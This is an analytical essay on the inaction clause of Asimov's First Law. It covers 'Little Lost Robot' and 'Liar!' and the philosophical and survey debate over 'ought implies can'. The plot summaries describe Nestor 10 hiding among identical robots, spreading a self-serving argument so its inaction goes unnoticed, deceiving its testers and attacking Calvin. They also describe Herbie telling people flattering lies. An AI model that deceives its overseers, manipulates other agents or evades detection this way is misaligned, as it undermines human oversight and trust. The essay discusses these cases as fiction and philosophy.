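# A robot's duty to prevent harm that lies outside its control

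## Asimov's inaction clause and the robots that could not obey it

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his science fiction. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, and it also forbids the robot to stand by and "allow a human being to come to harm" through inaction. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* (2021).

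Asimov thought of the Laws as engineering. In his introduction to *The Caves of Steel*, he recalls a conversation in December 1940 in which he and his editor, John W. Campbell, put into words the "built-in safeguards" that robots would have. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards like any other machine. In the stories, the Laws are part of the robot's fictional hardware, the "positronic brain", so a robot cannot simply decide to break them. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reports that Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. Clarke treats the stories as thought experiments about a design.

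The inaction clause, the second half of the First Law, gives a robot a duty to prevent harm, whereas the first half only prohibits causing it. The difficulty is that the clause makes no exception for dangers that are out of the robot's reach, hidden from it, or certain to end badly whatever it does.

### Why doing nothing satisfies one half of the Law

A robot can usually satisfy a prohibition, such as the one against injuring people, by doing nothing. The exceptions arise when the robot is already part of the danger. If it is holding a beam over someone's head or driving a truck at speed, it can injure people by shutting down. Prohibitions also do not compete for the robot's time, because refraining from injuring a thousand people takes no more effort than refraining from injuring one.

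A duty to prevent harm differs on each of these points. Whether a robot can fulfil it depends on where the danger is, how fast it is moving, what stands in the way, and whether anything within reach would stop it, most of which the robot does not control. Such duties can also conflict. Clarke describes a robot that can find no way to protect one of two people in equal danger without sacrificing the other. A prohibition on injuring either person would not have created this conflict.

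The duty also has no obvious limit. The blog post *Robots and heroes* (2003) asks whether any of Asimov's robots ever noticed that people come to harm all the time, and that by not fighting crime full-time it was allowing that harm. The post jokingly suggests that the next step is for all robots to become full-time superheroes. As a reading of the text, this is hard to fault, because the clause does not limit the duty to nearby harms or to people in the robot's care.

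Asimov later said he added the inaction clause because of Clough's *The Latest Decalogue*, a poem printed in Clough's *Poems* of 1862. The poem satirically rewrites the Ten Commandments to suit a comfortable, self-interested reader, and the sixth becomes "Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive / Officiously to keep alive". Clough is mocking people who could help but don't care to, and who consider themselves innocent because they killed no one. The inaction clause denies robots that excuse, but it also covers robots that are unable to help.

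### Three ways to lack control

A robot has *influence* over a harm if at least one of its available actions changes how likely or how severe the harm is. It has *control* if it also has enough information to pick the action that helps. Leaving severity aside, let p(a) be the probability of harm if the robot takes action a, where doing nothing counts as an action. The robot then has influence when p(a) is not the same for every action.

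A robot may lack control because it cannot act, whether because its battery is flat, a wall has fallen on it, or someone has ordered it to wait. Clarke observes that Asimov does not seem to have worked out how the Laws apply to a robot ordered to do nothing until called. If they do not apply to it, an attacker could neutralise a robotic security guard by ordering it to wait. Such a robot has only one available action, so p(a) has only one value.

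A fully mobile robot may still lack control over a harm because none of its actions affect the outcome. If someone falls from a roof a kilometre away, the probability of harm, p(a), is the same whether the robot runs, shouts or stands still.

A robot may also be able to affect an outcome without knowing which act would help. Suppose a man lies unconscious behind a locked door in a room filling with gas, and outside the door are two unmarked valves. One stops the leak and the other makes it worse. If the robot touches neither, the man dies with probability 0.5. Turning the right valve lowers this to 0, and turning the wrong one raises it to 1. The robot's choice of valve therefore determines whether he lives, but if it picks at random, his chance of dying is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as if it did nothing.

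### Three readings of the clause

What the clause requires in such cases depends on how one reads it, and at least three readings are possible.

On the strictest reading, the robot breaks the clause whenever a person comes to harm that the robot did not stop, whatever the reason. On a milder reading, the robot must take whichever available action reduces the harm most. This reading adds an ability condition, so the duty binds only when the robot can influence the outcome. On the third reading, the robot breaks the clause only if someone comes to harm because the robot fell short of what it should have done, given what it knew or ought to have known. Asimov moved toward this reading in a later novel, *The Naked Sun*, where a character adds the word "knowingly" to the Law.

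The table shows whether a robot can satisfy each reading in each situation.

| Situation | No harm may occur | The robot must do what it can | The robot must not be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot act | Only by luck | Yes, automatically | Yes, unless it brought about its own helplessness |
| Its acts change nothing | Only by luck | Yes, whatever it does | Yes, unless it threw away an earlier chance to help |
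| It does not know which act would help | Only by luck | Only by luck, if this means the act that would in fact help; yes, if a best guess is enough | Yes, unless its ignorance is its own doing |

A worried customer would want the strictest reading, because they want to stay unharmed. As a rule of conduct it is peculiar, because a robot can break it while trapped under a collapsed wall and unable to act. It also fits poorly with the word "allow", since nobody allows an earthquake. If allowing something implies that one could have stopped it, the clause already contains the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they are unable to do, which philosophers call "ought implies can".

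The two milder readings differ when a robot's inability to help results from an earlier failure. Suppose a robot lets its battery run down during the afternoon and so can do nothing when it sees a child fall into a pond that evening. It still satisfies the reading that requires only what it can do at the time. Most people would nevertheless blame the robot, or whoever was supposed to charge it, for the dead battery. Only the reading based on fault takes that earlier failure into account.

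### "Little Lost Robot"

Asimov treats the inaction clause most thoroughly in "Little Lost Robot" (March 1947, collected in *I, Robot*), in which engineers delete it. The story is set on Hyper Base, a research station among the asteroids where physicists work around hard radiation. Some jobs required a technician to stand briefly in a moderate gamma field, which did him no harm, but the nearest robot would rush in to drag him out. If the field was very weak, the robot succeeded, and work could not continue until someone had cleared all the robots away. If the field was slightly stronger, the radiation destroyed the robot's brain before it reached him, and the base lost an expensive machine.

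When the staff argued that a man could safely stay in the field for half an hour, the robots answered that he might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders to keep out did not help, because the First Law ranks above obedience, which ranks above the robots' own survival. By the letter of the Law, the robots were right. The inaction clause sets no minimum to the danger that triggers it, so even a remote chance of harm to a person outweighs any order and any number of wrecked robots. Robots went into the stronger fields even though they could not help anyone there, because the fields destroyed them on the way.

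The government then secretly obtained twelve robots of the NS-2 model, known as Nestors, with a shortened First Law: "No robot may harm a human being". They caused no serious trouble for nine months. Then Gerald Black, an irritable young physicist, hurls abuse at one of them, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary Nestors on a cargo ship. All 63 robots look the same and deny having worked at the base. The manufacturer sends its "robopsychologist", Susan Calvin, and its mathematical director, Peter Bogert, to identify Nestor 10.

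Calvin's immediate advice is to destroy all 63. When Bogert asks how a robot that may not harm anyone could be a danger, she describes a modified robot letting go of a heavy weight above a man. The robot knows that it is strong and quick enough to snatch the weight away in time, so letting go does not harm him and the shortened Law permits it. Once the weight is falling, gravity moves it, and the robot is "no longer the active medium". The robot can then change its mind and stand still. The shortened Law does not forbid inaction, so the robot can let the man die without ever breaking it.

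Bogert calls this a stretch of the imagination, and he has a point. Calvin's argument works only if the robot changes its mind between the release and the impact. A robot that meant from the start to let the weight hit would be killing the man at the moment of release, which the shortened Law forbids. A careful robot might also see the chance that it will change its mind as a risk of letting go. Still, Calvin's argument requires only one robot that is sure it will stop the weight when it lets go and is resentful a second later. Nestor 10 could be that robot, since it has just been insulted at length.

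Clarke concludes that implementing only part of the Law is risky. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than that robots need the whole clause. A narrower rule, requiring a robot to deal with any danger it has created, would make it catch the weight without making it interfere with the technicians in their gamma field. Nobody in the story suggests this. The characters see a choice between a duty to prevent every harm and no such duty at all. In the end, the general in charge agrees to destroy the other modified Nestors and use normal robots or none.

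### Three tests on 63 robots

Calvin needs a situation to identify Nestor 10, one in which a robot with the full First Law must move and a robot without the inaction clause will not. In the first test, a man sits in a chair while the robots watch from separate cells. A weight drops towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The experimenters run the test ten times, and all 63 robots spring forward every time. Bogert explains that the 62 normal robots have a "forced reaction" that they cannot suppress, even after they have learned that the man will be safe. Nestor 10 could have stayed seated but chose to imitate them.

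For the second test, Calvin puts high-tension cables between the robots and the man and tells the robots in advance that touching the cables means death, though a relay would in fact cut the current at once. She expects the normal robots to try to save the man even though they believe it will destroy them, because the First Law takes priority over the Third. Nestor 10, which has no inaction clause and no orders, should be able only to protect itself. None of the 63 robots moves when the weight falls.

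Calvin interviews the robots one at a time. The twenty-eighth explains that the prospect of its own destruction would not have stopped it from trying to save the man. But if it were destroyed on the way, he would die anyway and its destruction would achieve nothing. It would also be unable to save someone else who might come to harm later. Calvin has heard the same account, with small variations, from the 27 robots before it. She asks whether the robot thought of this by itself. It says that another robot had the idea when they were talking the night before, and that it sounded reasonable.

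A robot that sits still has done what it can only if its acts would certainly change nothing. The First Law takes absolute priority over the Third, so a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the man would have to take it, even if the attempt would destroy it. Calvin had told the robots that the cables would kill them, but no one had told them that a dying robot could not help. A heavy machine already moving at speed might knock the weight or the chair as it fell.

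The appeal to future victims is more interesting because it compares human lives with other human lives, so the ranking of the Laws does not rule it out. But it would also excuse a robot from nearly every rescue that would destroy it, including those likely to succeed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot can expect to save two people over the rest of its working life, and that a rescue that will destroy it has a 90 per cent chance of saving one person. Staying put then saves 2 people on average, and going saves 0.9. The twenty-eighth robot does not take the argument this far. It uses it only to support a decision it has already reached because it judged the man beyond saving.

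The robots also treated crossing the cables as the only way to help. They knew beforehand that a man would be in danger, and they could have told him so, begged Calvin to call off the test, or shouted when the weight began to fall. In Asimov's story, they sat quietly and stared instead. Once they concluded that they could not rescue the man, they behaved as though they owed him nothing else. A fallback duty, meaning what they owe when they cannot fulfill the main duty, would have required them at least to speak up.

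Calvin infers that the idea came from Nestor 10, which needed the other robots to sit still so that its own stillness would go unnoticed. A bad motive does not make an argument false, but it is a reason to check the premises, and the robots checked none of them. The premise about the cables was a lie that Calvin herself had told them.

The full clause had not always worked like this. Ordinary robots at the base used to run into fields that killed them before they could help, the kind of useless death that the twenty-eighth robot refuses. Perhaps they could not tell a weak field from a strong one, or the argument had not occurred to them. The first test is also odd, because the robots were still compelled to act when they knew the man was safe, whereas in the second test believing he was doomed released them. The most likely explanation is that jumping forward in the first test posed no danger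 to them, so even a very weak impulse from the First Law was enough to move them.

In the third test Calvin uses Nestor 10's own argument against it. She keeps the robots apart so that they cannot talk to each other, and sits in the chair herself. Bogert tells each robot beforehand that gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger. He says the rays would destroy its brain instantly, so if it detects them it may as well stay where it is. The robot he is interviewing is openly relieved. The radiation is really harmless infrared. Normal Nestors can detect radiation but cannot identify its type, which Nestor 10 learned to do from the physicists at the base. When the weight falls, 62 robots stay seated and one gets up, takes two steps and stops. Nestor 10 had recognised the infrared and expected the others to rush forward, forgetting for a moment that they knew less than it did. Once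 Calvin has identified it, it advances on her and forces her down, and Black floods the room with gamma rays for five seconds to stop it.

All 63 robots could have crossed the room, but they held different beliefs about whether they could, and this explains who moved. The robots with a duty to rescue Calvin therefore sat still, and the only one to set out had no such duty. The force beam was again there to protect her, so her life did not depend on any of them. If the weight had been a real threat, the seated robots would have broken the clause on its strictest reading. They would also have failed to do what they could, if that means what was really open to them. It would be hard to blame them, because they had relied on what the person in charge plainly told them. This suggests a practical weakness in any duty that lapses when the robot is powerless. Anyone who can persuade the robot that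 it is powerless can suspend the duty, as Nestor 10 did in an overnight conversation and Bogert did in a short interview.

Clarke's rule is that a robot no longer falls under the First Law when it knows it is powerless to prevent a harm, so it falls back on the Third and does not sacrifice itself in vain. He cites the story that the falling weight comes from. The rule is a fair summary of how the robots behave in the last two tests, though "knows" is too strong, because they had been misinformed both times. But in the story the rule begins as an argument that a robot in hiding invented to protect itself, and it spreads because it sounded reasonable. Clarke adds that the Laws themselves do not supply this exception, which depends on the robot's presumed skill at analysing decisions, and he is surely right about this.

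### Robots that break down and robots that pick at random

The seated robots at Hyper Base were calm because they thought nothing they did could matter. In "Liar!" a robot called Herbie is in a worse position, because everything it does causes harm. Herbie can read minds, so it counts hurt feelings as harm and tells people what they want to hear. It assures Calvin that a colleague loves her when he is about to marry someone else. When she finds out, she takes revenge by confronting Herbie with a dilemma. Bogert and his director, Alfred Lanning, badly want to know what went wrong in Herbie's assembly. Herbie knows, but it would wound them to get the answer from a machine. Herbie must not tell them, because that would hurt them, but it must tell them, because keeping the answer from them would hurt them too. Calvin repeats this until Herbie screams and collapses for good.

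The two halves of Calvin's chant match the two halves of the First Law, because telling would injure people and silence would allow harm through inaction. A robot with the modified Nestors' First Law, which lacks the inaction clause, could have escaped the dilemma by saying nothing. That clause alone rules out silence, and it does so on the strictest reading, under which the robot fails if anyone is hurt at all. Herbie can influence which harm occurs but cannot prevent harm altogether. In "Escape!", a later story in the same collection, Calvin explains that a dilemma at its mildest disorders half of a robot's relays and at its worst burns out every path in its brain.

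Asimov eventually gave his robots a better response to such dilemmas than freezing. In a passage that Clarke quotes from *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), a robot facing two exactly equal evils "chooses one or the other in a completely unpredictable way" and then sticks to its choice. Someone still comes to harm, so random choice does not satisfy the strictest reading of the inaction clause, but it does satisfy the requirement that the robot do what it can, since no better option existed. Not every robot can do this. The novel opens with a messenger robot that has orders to summon a detective, who gives it a nearly equal order to go away. The robot turns back and forth and then stands vibrating on the spot, and its speech clears only when the detective withdraws his order.

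Random choice is of limited use because exact ties must be rare and a robot can identify them only by its own estimates. Another line that Clarke quotes from the novel may matter more: "Harm through an active deed outweighs, in general, harm through passivity". This ranks the prohibition on causing harm above the duty to prevent it when the harms are roughly equal, which the original First Law does not do. Under this ranking, Herbie's dilemma would not have been a tie, and the robot could have stayed silent and kept working, though two mathematicians would have been disappointed.

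## Whether anyone can be obliged to do the impossible

Clarke's rule that a powerless robot no longer falls under the First Law is a special case of an older principle, "ought implies can". Most moral philosophers accept some form of it and usually credit it to Immanuel Kant. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, reports that scholars have also traced it to the theologians Pelagius and Augustine, and he compares it to a Roman legal maxim that no one is obliged to do the impossible. If the principle is true, the inaction clause applies only when the robot is able to prevent the harm, whether or not Asimov wrote that condition into it. Otherwise, a robot trapped under a collapsed wall can still fail in its duty, and the strictest reading of the clause is less peculiar than it looks.

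Kant wrote that "Duty commands nothing but what we can do". Buckwalter and Turri (2015) quote this line in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, along with another in which Kant reasons from a duty to an ability, arguing that we must be capable of becoming better people because the moral law commands it. Modern philosophers mostly reason in the other direction, from an inability to the absence of a duty, and scholars disagree about how Kant himself understood the principle. The modern direction is the useful one for machines, because an engineer can write a duty to rescue into a robot's specification without making the robot able to perform the rescue.

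### What "can" means

The principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do depends on what "can" means. Disproving Pythagoras's theorem is logically impossible. Running faster than light to save a baby lying in front of a train, another of Vranas's examples, is logically possible but physically impossible. Swimming out to a drowning child is physically possible, but someone who never learned to swim lacks the skill. A student with no draft at 8:57 may be able to write a paper but cannot hand one in by nine. Each sense of "can" is narrower than the one before, so a principle that uses it releases people from more duties. Vranas notes that even opponents of the principle tend to accept it for logical impossibility. The dispute is about skill and time, and most failed rescues fail for lack of one or the other.

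Vranas defends a demanding version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". He argues that it follows from the concepts themselves that an agent with an obligation to do something at a given time has both the ability and the opportunity at that time to do it. The obligations he means depend on the facts rather than on the agent's evidence, and other obligations may outweigh them. Ability consists of skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity is a situation that lets the agent use them, so a good chess player has the ability but not the opportunity to beat someone who refuses to play.

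On this definition, a robot "can" carry out a rescue even if the rescue will destroy it or will probably fail. The definition is stricter about knowledge, which makes Vranas's "can" closer to control than to influence. Vranas holds that someone who does not know chess but happens to move the pieces legally is not playing chess. Similarly, the robot facing two unmarked valves can turn either of them but arguably cannot stop the leak, because it does not know how.

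Philosophers differ over when an obstacle inside the agent makes an act impossible. Elzein's *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* (2020) includes a definition by Ishtiyaque Haji that requires psychological as well as physical ability, and adds that the act must not be strictly out of the agent's control. Vranas counts smokers as able to stop because they do so on aeroplanes. But he also imagines a pyromaniac who uncontrollably sets fires when she smells a certain perfume, and he compares her to a malfunctioning robot, to which the concept of obligation does not apply.

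The time at which obligation and ability are compared matters as much as the definition of "can". Suppose that in the morning someone can still keep an evening appointment, but at noon they miss their flight. The principle that "ought" implies "can" compares obligation and ability at the same moment, so they have the obligation in the morning and lose it at noon. The counterexamples concern whether missing the flight is enough to end the obligation.

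### Guidance, fairness and reasons

One argument that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible is that obligations exist to guide action. A robot cannot follow an instruction to catch a man who is falling from a roof a kilometre away. On this argument, people cannot have an obligation to do what they cannot do, because it makes no sense to advise them to do it. Vranas opens his paper with a dialogue that shows the weakness in this reasoning. A student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper asks what to do, and the professor answers that the student still has an obligation to hand it in by nine. When the student complains that this is useless advice, the professor replies that it is not advice but a remark about the student's obligations. Advice to write the paper would have been useful yesterday, when the student could still have followed it. The professor's position is consistent,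 since a duty could exist even when mentioning it helps nobody.

A second argument is that it is unfair to blame or punish people for what they could not avoid. Few would deny this, but someone may fail in a duty and have a perfect excuse. The argument therefore supports the principle that "ought" implies "can" only if everyone who fails in a duty deserves blame for it, which opponents of the principle deny. Vranas accepts the principle but thinks that neither argument establishes his version of it.

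Vranas's argument has three steps. If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it. If the agent has a reason to do it, doing it is one of the agent's potential actions. A potential action is, by definition, something the agent can do. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Vranas finds almost tautological, though he admits that it may be more controversial than the conclusion. Anyone who thinks that a penniless debtor still has a reason to pay will reject that step.

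The principle gets better support from the consequences of rejecting it. If the good an act would do were enough to give someone a reason to do it, whether or not they could, a parent would have a reason to outrun light to reach a child, and a person under nuclear attack would have a reason to make the missile vanish by waving at it. Blumberg, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, cites a similar example from Bart Streumer, that you ought to travel back in time and prevent the crusades. Streumer (2010), in *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps*, holds that there cannot be a reason for a person to do something if it is impossible that they will do it. Critics object that if Jane somehow did travel back and prevent slavery, she would surely have a reason to do so. Streumer agrees that she would have a reason once she became able to do it.

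Streumer's 2010 paper replies to Ulrike Heuer, who holds that people can have reasons to do things they cannot do, as long as they can take efficient steps towards doing them. A robot that cannot lift a beam unaided but can fetch a jack is able to lift the beam within a few minutes, so it is not an example of having a reason to do the impossible.

The missile and crusades examples are strong evidence against duties to break the laws of physics. They are less decisive for a robot that arrives two minutes late, because "you ought to have been here by now" does not sound absurd in the same way.

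### A missed lunch, a stolen loan and two swimmers

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, has argued since the 1980s that "ought" does not entail "can", using cases such as a person who makes himself unable to keep a promise. In a version he and his colleagues later used in an experiment, Adams promises to meet his friend Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. He decides he would rather not go and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to arrive on time. If "ought" entailed "can", Adams would no longer have a duty to meet Brown at noon, and he would have escaped it through the same conduct that makes people angry with him.

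The standard reply is that Adams's duty to be there at noon has ended, but that he had already breached an earlier duty not to make himself unable to come. Vranas supports this with the example of a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. If he phones at 8:57, she may well say that he ought to be there by nine, but she may say much the same at 9:01, when nobody thinks he still has that obligation. If he asks what he should do now, she might tell him to come back as soon as he can, but it would be odd to tell him to come back by nine. And if she cancels the wedding just after he boards, he is still to blame for boarding.

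Vranas also tries to show directly that an obligation can lapse before its deadline. You have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but you lost it abroad. At 8:30 someone offers to sell you the only other copy, which would please your friend just as much. You ought to buy it and give it to your friend, and it seems that you do not also have to return the lost one. The example is not conclusive, because an opponent could answer that you do have both duties and that your friend will kindly accept one book for both.

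The reply answers the charge that the principle lets Adams off. He failed in a duty when he stayed at home, he is to blame, and he owes Brown an apology. None of this proves that his duty to be at lunch has ended, but we can say everything that matters about him without assuming that it continues. Anyone writing rules then has to include the earlier duty, as a separate duty to stay able to act. An inaction clause with only an ability condition would excuse a robot that let its battery run flat.

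Courts sometimes reason in the same way. Vranas mentions a speeding case in which the driver's cruise control had stuck and he could not switch it off. The court held him liable for having switched it on.

A debtor who is robbed at 8:50, with a loan due at nine, is a harder case because she may have done nothing wrong earlier. Vranas argues that her duty to pay by nine lapses and is replaced by a duty to pay as soon as she can, perhaps with interest. He says such replacement duties do not require a breach, since a bank can also agree to extend a loan in return for a penalty. This seems right about the nine o'clock payment. But the loan itself did not end at 8:50, which is why she, and not the next customer in the queue, still owes the bank money tomorrow. Similarly, a robot assigned to a swimming pool is still responsible for the pool when someone jams its door, even though it has no duty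 then to reach a swimmer within ten seconds.

In a moral dilemma, an agent has two duties and can fulfil only one. For example, a lifeguard ought to save each of two swimmers, but they are too far apart for her to reach both. If her duties add up to a duty to save both, she has a duty to do the impossible, and here too she may have done nothing wrong beforehand. Vranas replies that she can have conflicting obligations but only one final obligation once all the reasons are considered, just as ten numbers have only one sum. Presumably that obligation is to save one swimmer or the other. This handles the lifeguard's case, but the comparison with addition assumes that moral reasons always combine into one verdict. Believers in genuine dilemmas deny this, and Vranas himself calls his defence very sketchy. Still, a robot with two people to rescue needs a single verdict in any case.

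Some positions fall between accepting and rejecting the principle. Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that a speaker who says "ought" normally suggests "can" without strictly implying it, much as "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. King, in *'Ought Implies Can'*, argues that this proposal fails on its own terms, partly because speakers cannot cancel the suggestion as they can with ordinary hints. Bradley, in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, thinks that the meaning of "ought" changes with context, so that the principle holds when the word is about deciding what to do and fails when it is about how things would ideally be. This fits the wedding example well, since the woman can say that he ought to be there without telling him to be there by nine. It also suggests that a rule for a robot should include the ability condition, because the robot has to decide what to do.

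### What happens when researchers ask people

Philosophers on both sides have relied on what sounds natural to say, and in 2015 Buckwalter and Turri tested what members of the public would say. They ran eight experiments with US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with about 40 people in each condition. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown from the airport but is in a serious car accident that day. Participants chose between four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Eighty per cent answered that Walter was obligated to pick up Brown but not physically able to, and every participant who read this story agreed that he was literally unable to go.

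The result held across many variations. Even when no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, 95 per cent said the bystander ought to save her, though the only other option was that he "ought not to", which is a strange thing to choose. Participants did not attribute obligation in every case. When asked about legal obligation, 74 per cent said a paralysed bystander had none. They also judged blame differently from obligation. In the last experiment, with 79 participants, 85 per cent of one group said Walter was obligated but unable, while 97 per cent of the other group said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

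Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the original result came from the wording of the answers. Walter's story begins with an obligation and ends with an inability, so even a reader who thinks the accident ended the obligation could reasonably summarise it as "obligated, but not able". In a study of 123 people, they first reproduced the original result, with 88 per cent choosing that answer. When they changed the connecting words to offer "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able", only 5 per cent chose "obligated". Reversing the two halves of the original sentence alone lowered the figure to 47.5 per cent. They also asked 31 people who had given the original answer whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident, and 23 said no.

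The same researchers then retold four of the stories with small changes and asked whether the person was "still" obligated under the circumstances. The table shows the share of participants who said yes.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Injured driver who promised a lift | 80% | Under 1% (1 of 127) |
| Paralysed playground safety worker who sees broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% (12 of 86) |
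| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% (9 of 42) |
| Suddenly paralysed bystander and a drowning girl | 88% | 27% (11 of 41) |

Kurthy and colleagues asked better questions, but their account does not explain every result. Buckwalter and Turri also tested a version of the last story in which the man's legs had been paralysed since birth. He could never have saved the girl, so his obligation cannot date from a time when he was able to. Yet 95 per cent of participants said that he ought to save her, and 85 per cent said so when the question used the word "duty". Kurthy and colleagues did not rerun that version, but they suggest that some participants were only confirming that a drowning child needs help, which might explain this result.

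Neither team tested cases in which someone causes their own inability. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) did so in *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral "Ought" Judgments for Impossible Actions*, using a story about a man called Adams. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes the results. In the version where Adams's car breaks down on the way, 68 per cent of participants denied that at 11:45 he still ought to meet Brown at noon. In the version where he stays at home on purpose, 60 per cent agreed that he still ought to. He cannot get there in time in either version, so the difference seems to come from his fault.

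In a second experiment, the man was not at fault. Among participants who accepted that he could not keep his promise, Chituc and colleagues found that judgements of obligation correlated with judgements of blame (r = 0.24) but hardly at all with judgements of ability (r = 0.07). Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the data from a third experiment and found that obligation correlated with both blame (r = 0.40) and ability (r = 0.32). They also think that some participants may have misread the story of Adams, since it is odd to promise a friend lunch and then stay at home without a word. They may be right, but people often behave this way.

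Later work has not settled the matter. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi followed up his own earlier study to answer objections from two members of Kurthy's team, and again found no support for the idea that the principle is intuitive. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, also found people saying that someone ought to do what they judged that person unable to do, but the answers depended on whether participants took the actor's position or an observer's. Buckwalter and Turri had found a similar difference, with 89 per cent choosing "obligated but unable" when the story was about "you" and 76 per cent when it was about Walter. It is hard to infer what "ought" means from answers that change with perspective. *How ought exceeds but implies can* (Turri, 2017) tests a theory that may explain some of the conflict. On this theory,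 "ought" both describes responsibilities and encourages people to fulfil them, and only the encouragement depends on ability.

Henne and colleagues defend using surveys to test whether "ought" implies "can". If most competent speakers were happy to call a woman a bachelor, they argue, "bachelor" would not entail "male". Surveys are a fair test of claims about meaning, such as Vranas's. But Vranas also holds that an entailment can take some thought to see, and Buckwalter and Turri paid participants 30 cents for about two minutes' work. A survey also cannot show whether Adams has a duty at 11:45, because most people could be wrong about that. Henne and colleagues add that if the principle is not true by virtue of its meaning, it is hard to see why it would be true at all. But it could be a moral truth, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their data may not bear on some arguments for it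 from the nature of deliberation. In his lecture *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, Van Inwagen likewise treats what the survey results mean and how they bear on the truth of the principle as separate topics.

These studies are still useful to anyone who has to explain a robot's conduct to the public. Whether people say that a helpless person has a "duty" depends heavily on how they are asked, but their reluctance to blame that person varies much less and appears in both teams' results.

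### Four questions about one death

Participants in this debate often fail to distinguish four questions: whether there was a duty, whether anyone breached it, whether anyone is to blame, and whether the outcome was bad. In the earlier example, a robot sees a man fall from a roof a kilometre away. Both sides can agree that the outcome is bad and that the robot is not to blame for failing to catch him. A defender of "ought implies can" will say that the robot had no duty to catch him and so breached nothing. An opponent may say that it had the duty and breached it, but without blame. This disagreement is real, but it doesn't affect what the robot should have done.

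Vranas describes someone who has every reason to believe that pressing a button at midnight will prevent two trains from colliding, but who inexcusably forgets to press it. The trains collide, though the button was dead and pressing it would have changed nothing. On his account, this person never had an objective obligation to press the button but is clearly to blame for not doing so, because they failed to do what the evidence required. A signalling robot in the same position would have had no influence over the crash but would still have a serious fault. An investigator who asked only whether the robot could have prevented the crash would clear it and put it back to work with the fault unfixed.

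A breach can also go unnoticed when the outcome is good. If a passer-by pulls the child out of the pond, nobody drowns, but the robot with the flat battery has still failed in its earlier duty to keep itself charged. Omissions in general raise the further question of whether a machine can deserve blame or only the people behind it can, so "fault" is a safer word than "blame" for the robot's part.

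### What the robot still owes

Some of the most useful answers in the survey by Kurthy and colleagues described different duties from the ones the researchers had asked about, as the researchers themselves point out. Asked to explain why the paralysed playground worker was still obligated to remove the glass, some participants said that he should call out to the children or to another adult, although the story stated that he could not speak. Others said that he should clear it up as soon as he recovered. The one participant who thought that Walter was still obligated wanted him to send notice and appoint a proxy. Most of those who thought that the lifeguard was still obligated said that she should at least try to reach both swimmers. People evidently expect something from a rescuer even when the rescue is impossible.

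How much counts as a fallback depends on how the main duty is worded. *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* (Vranas, 2024) describes an accountant who is responsible for a company's tax return. The return must be filed by five, but an assistant may file it. At 4:55 the computer network crashes, and the accountant can no longer get it filed in time by any means. A duty to rescue can likewise require a result, whoever brings it about. If the robot's duty is that the trapped man gets out, fetching a firefighter who frees him fulfils it completely, whereas the same act is a fallback if the robot's duty is to pull him out itself.

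Fallback duties also cause trouble for anyone who wants a machine to reason about them. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about duties that apply when someone neglects another duty. It consists of four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them that he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
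4. He does not go.

These four sentences are consistent in English, and none of them follows from the others. In the simplest logic of obligation, Op means that p is true in every ideal situation. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them". The sentences become Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two imply Ot, so Jones ought to tell them, but the other two imply O¬t, so he ought not to. The logic rules out having both, so the four sentences are contradictory in it.

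Writing the third sentence as O(¬g → ¬t) removes the contradiction, but the sentence then follows from Og alone. Jones goes in every ideal situation, so anything is true there "if he does not go". O(¬g → t) follows for the same reason, and Jones gets no guidance about what to do if he stays at home. This happens because the logic describes only ideal situations, while a fallback duty applies when the situation is already worse than that. Logicians have since developed conditional obligations, written O(t | g), which concern the best of the situations in which g is true, so O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g) are compatible.

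The same problem can arise in a rescue. A robot should tell other rescuers if it is on its way to a trapped man, and must not tell them so if it isn't, because they will use the message to decide whether to go elsewhere. With the simple logic, a robot that failed to set out would derive contradictory instructions or none.

The ability condition removes part of the difficulty. Once the robot cannot reach the man, it no longer has a duty to go, so no duty to announce its arrival follows. But Jones could have gone, so the condition doesn't resolve his case. A robot that can go but doesn't still has its main duty, in addition to the fallback duties. Otherwise, it could replace its duty to rescue someone with a duty to make a phone call just by deciding not to go.

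If the robot really cannot prevent the harm, it owes the following, in order of priority:

1. Lessen the harm. A robot that cannot stop a runaway cart may be able to slow it down.
2. Warn the people in danger, who may be able to move even if the robot cannot move them.
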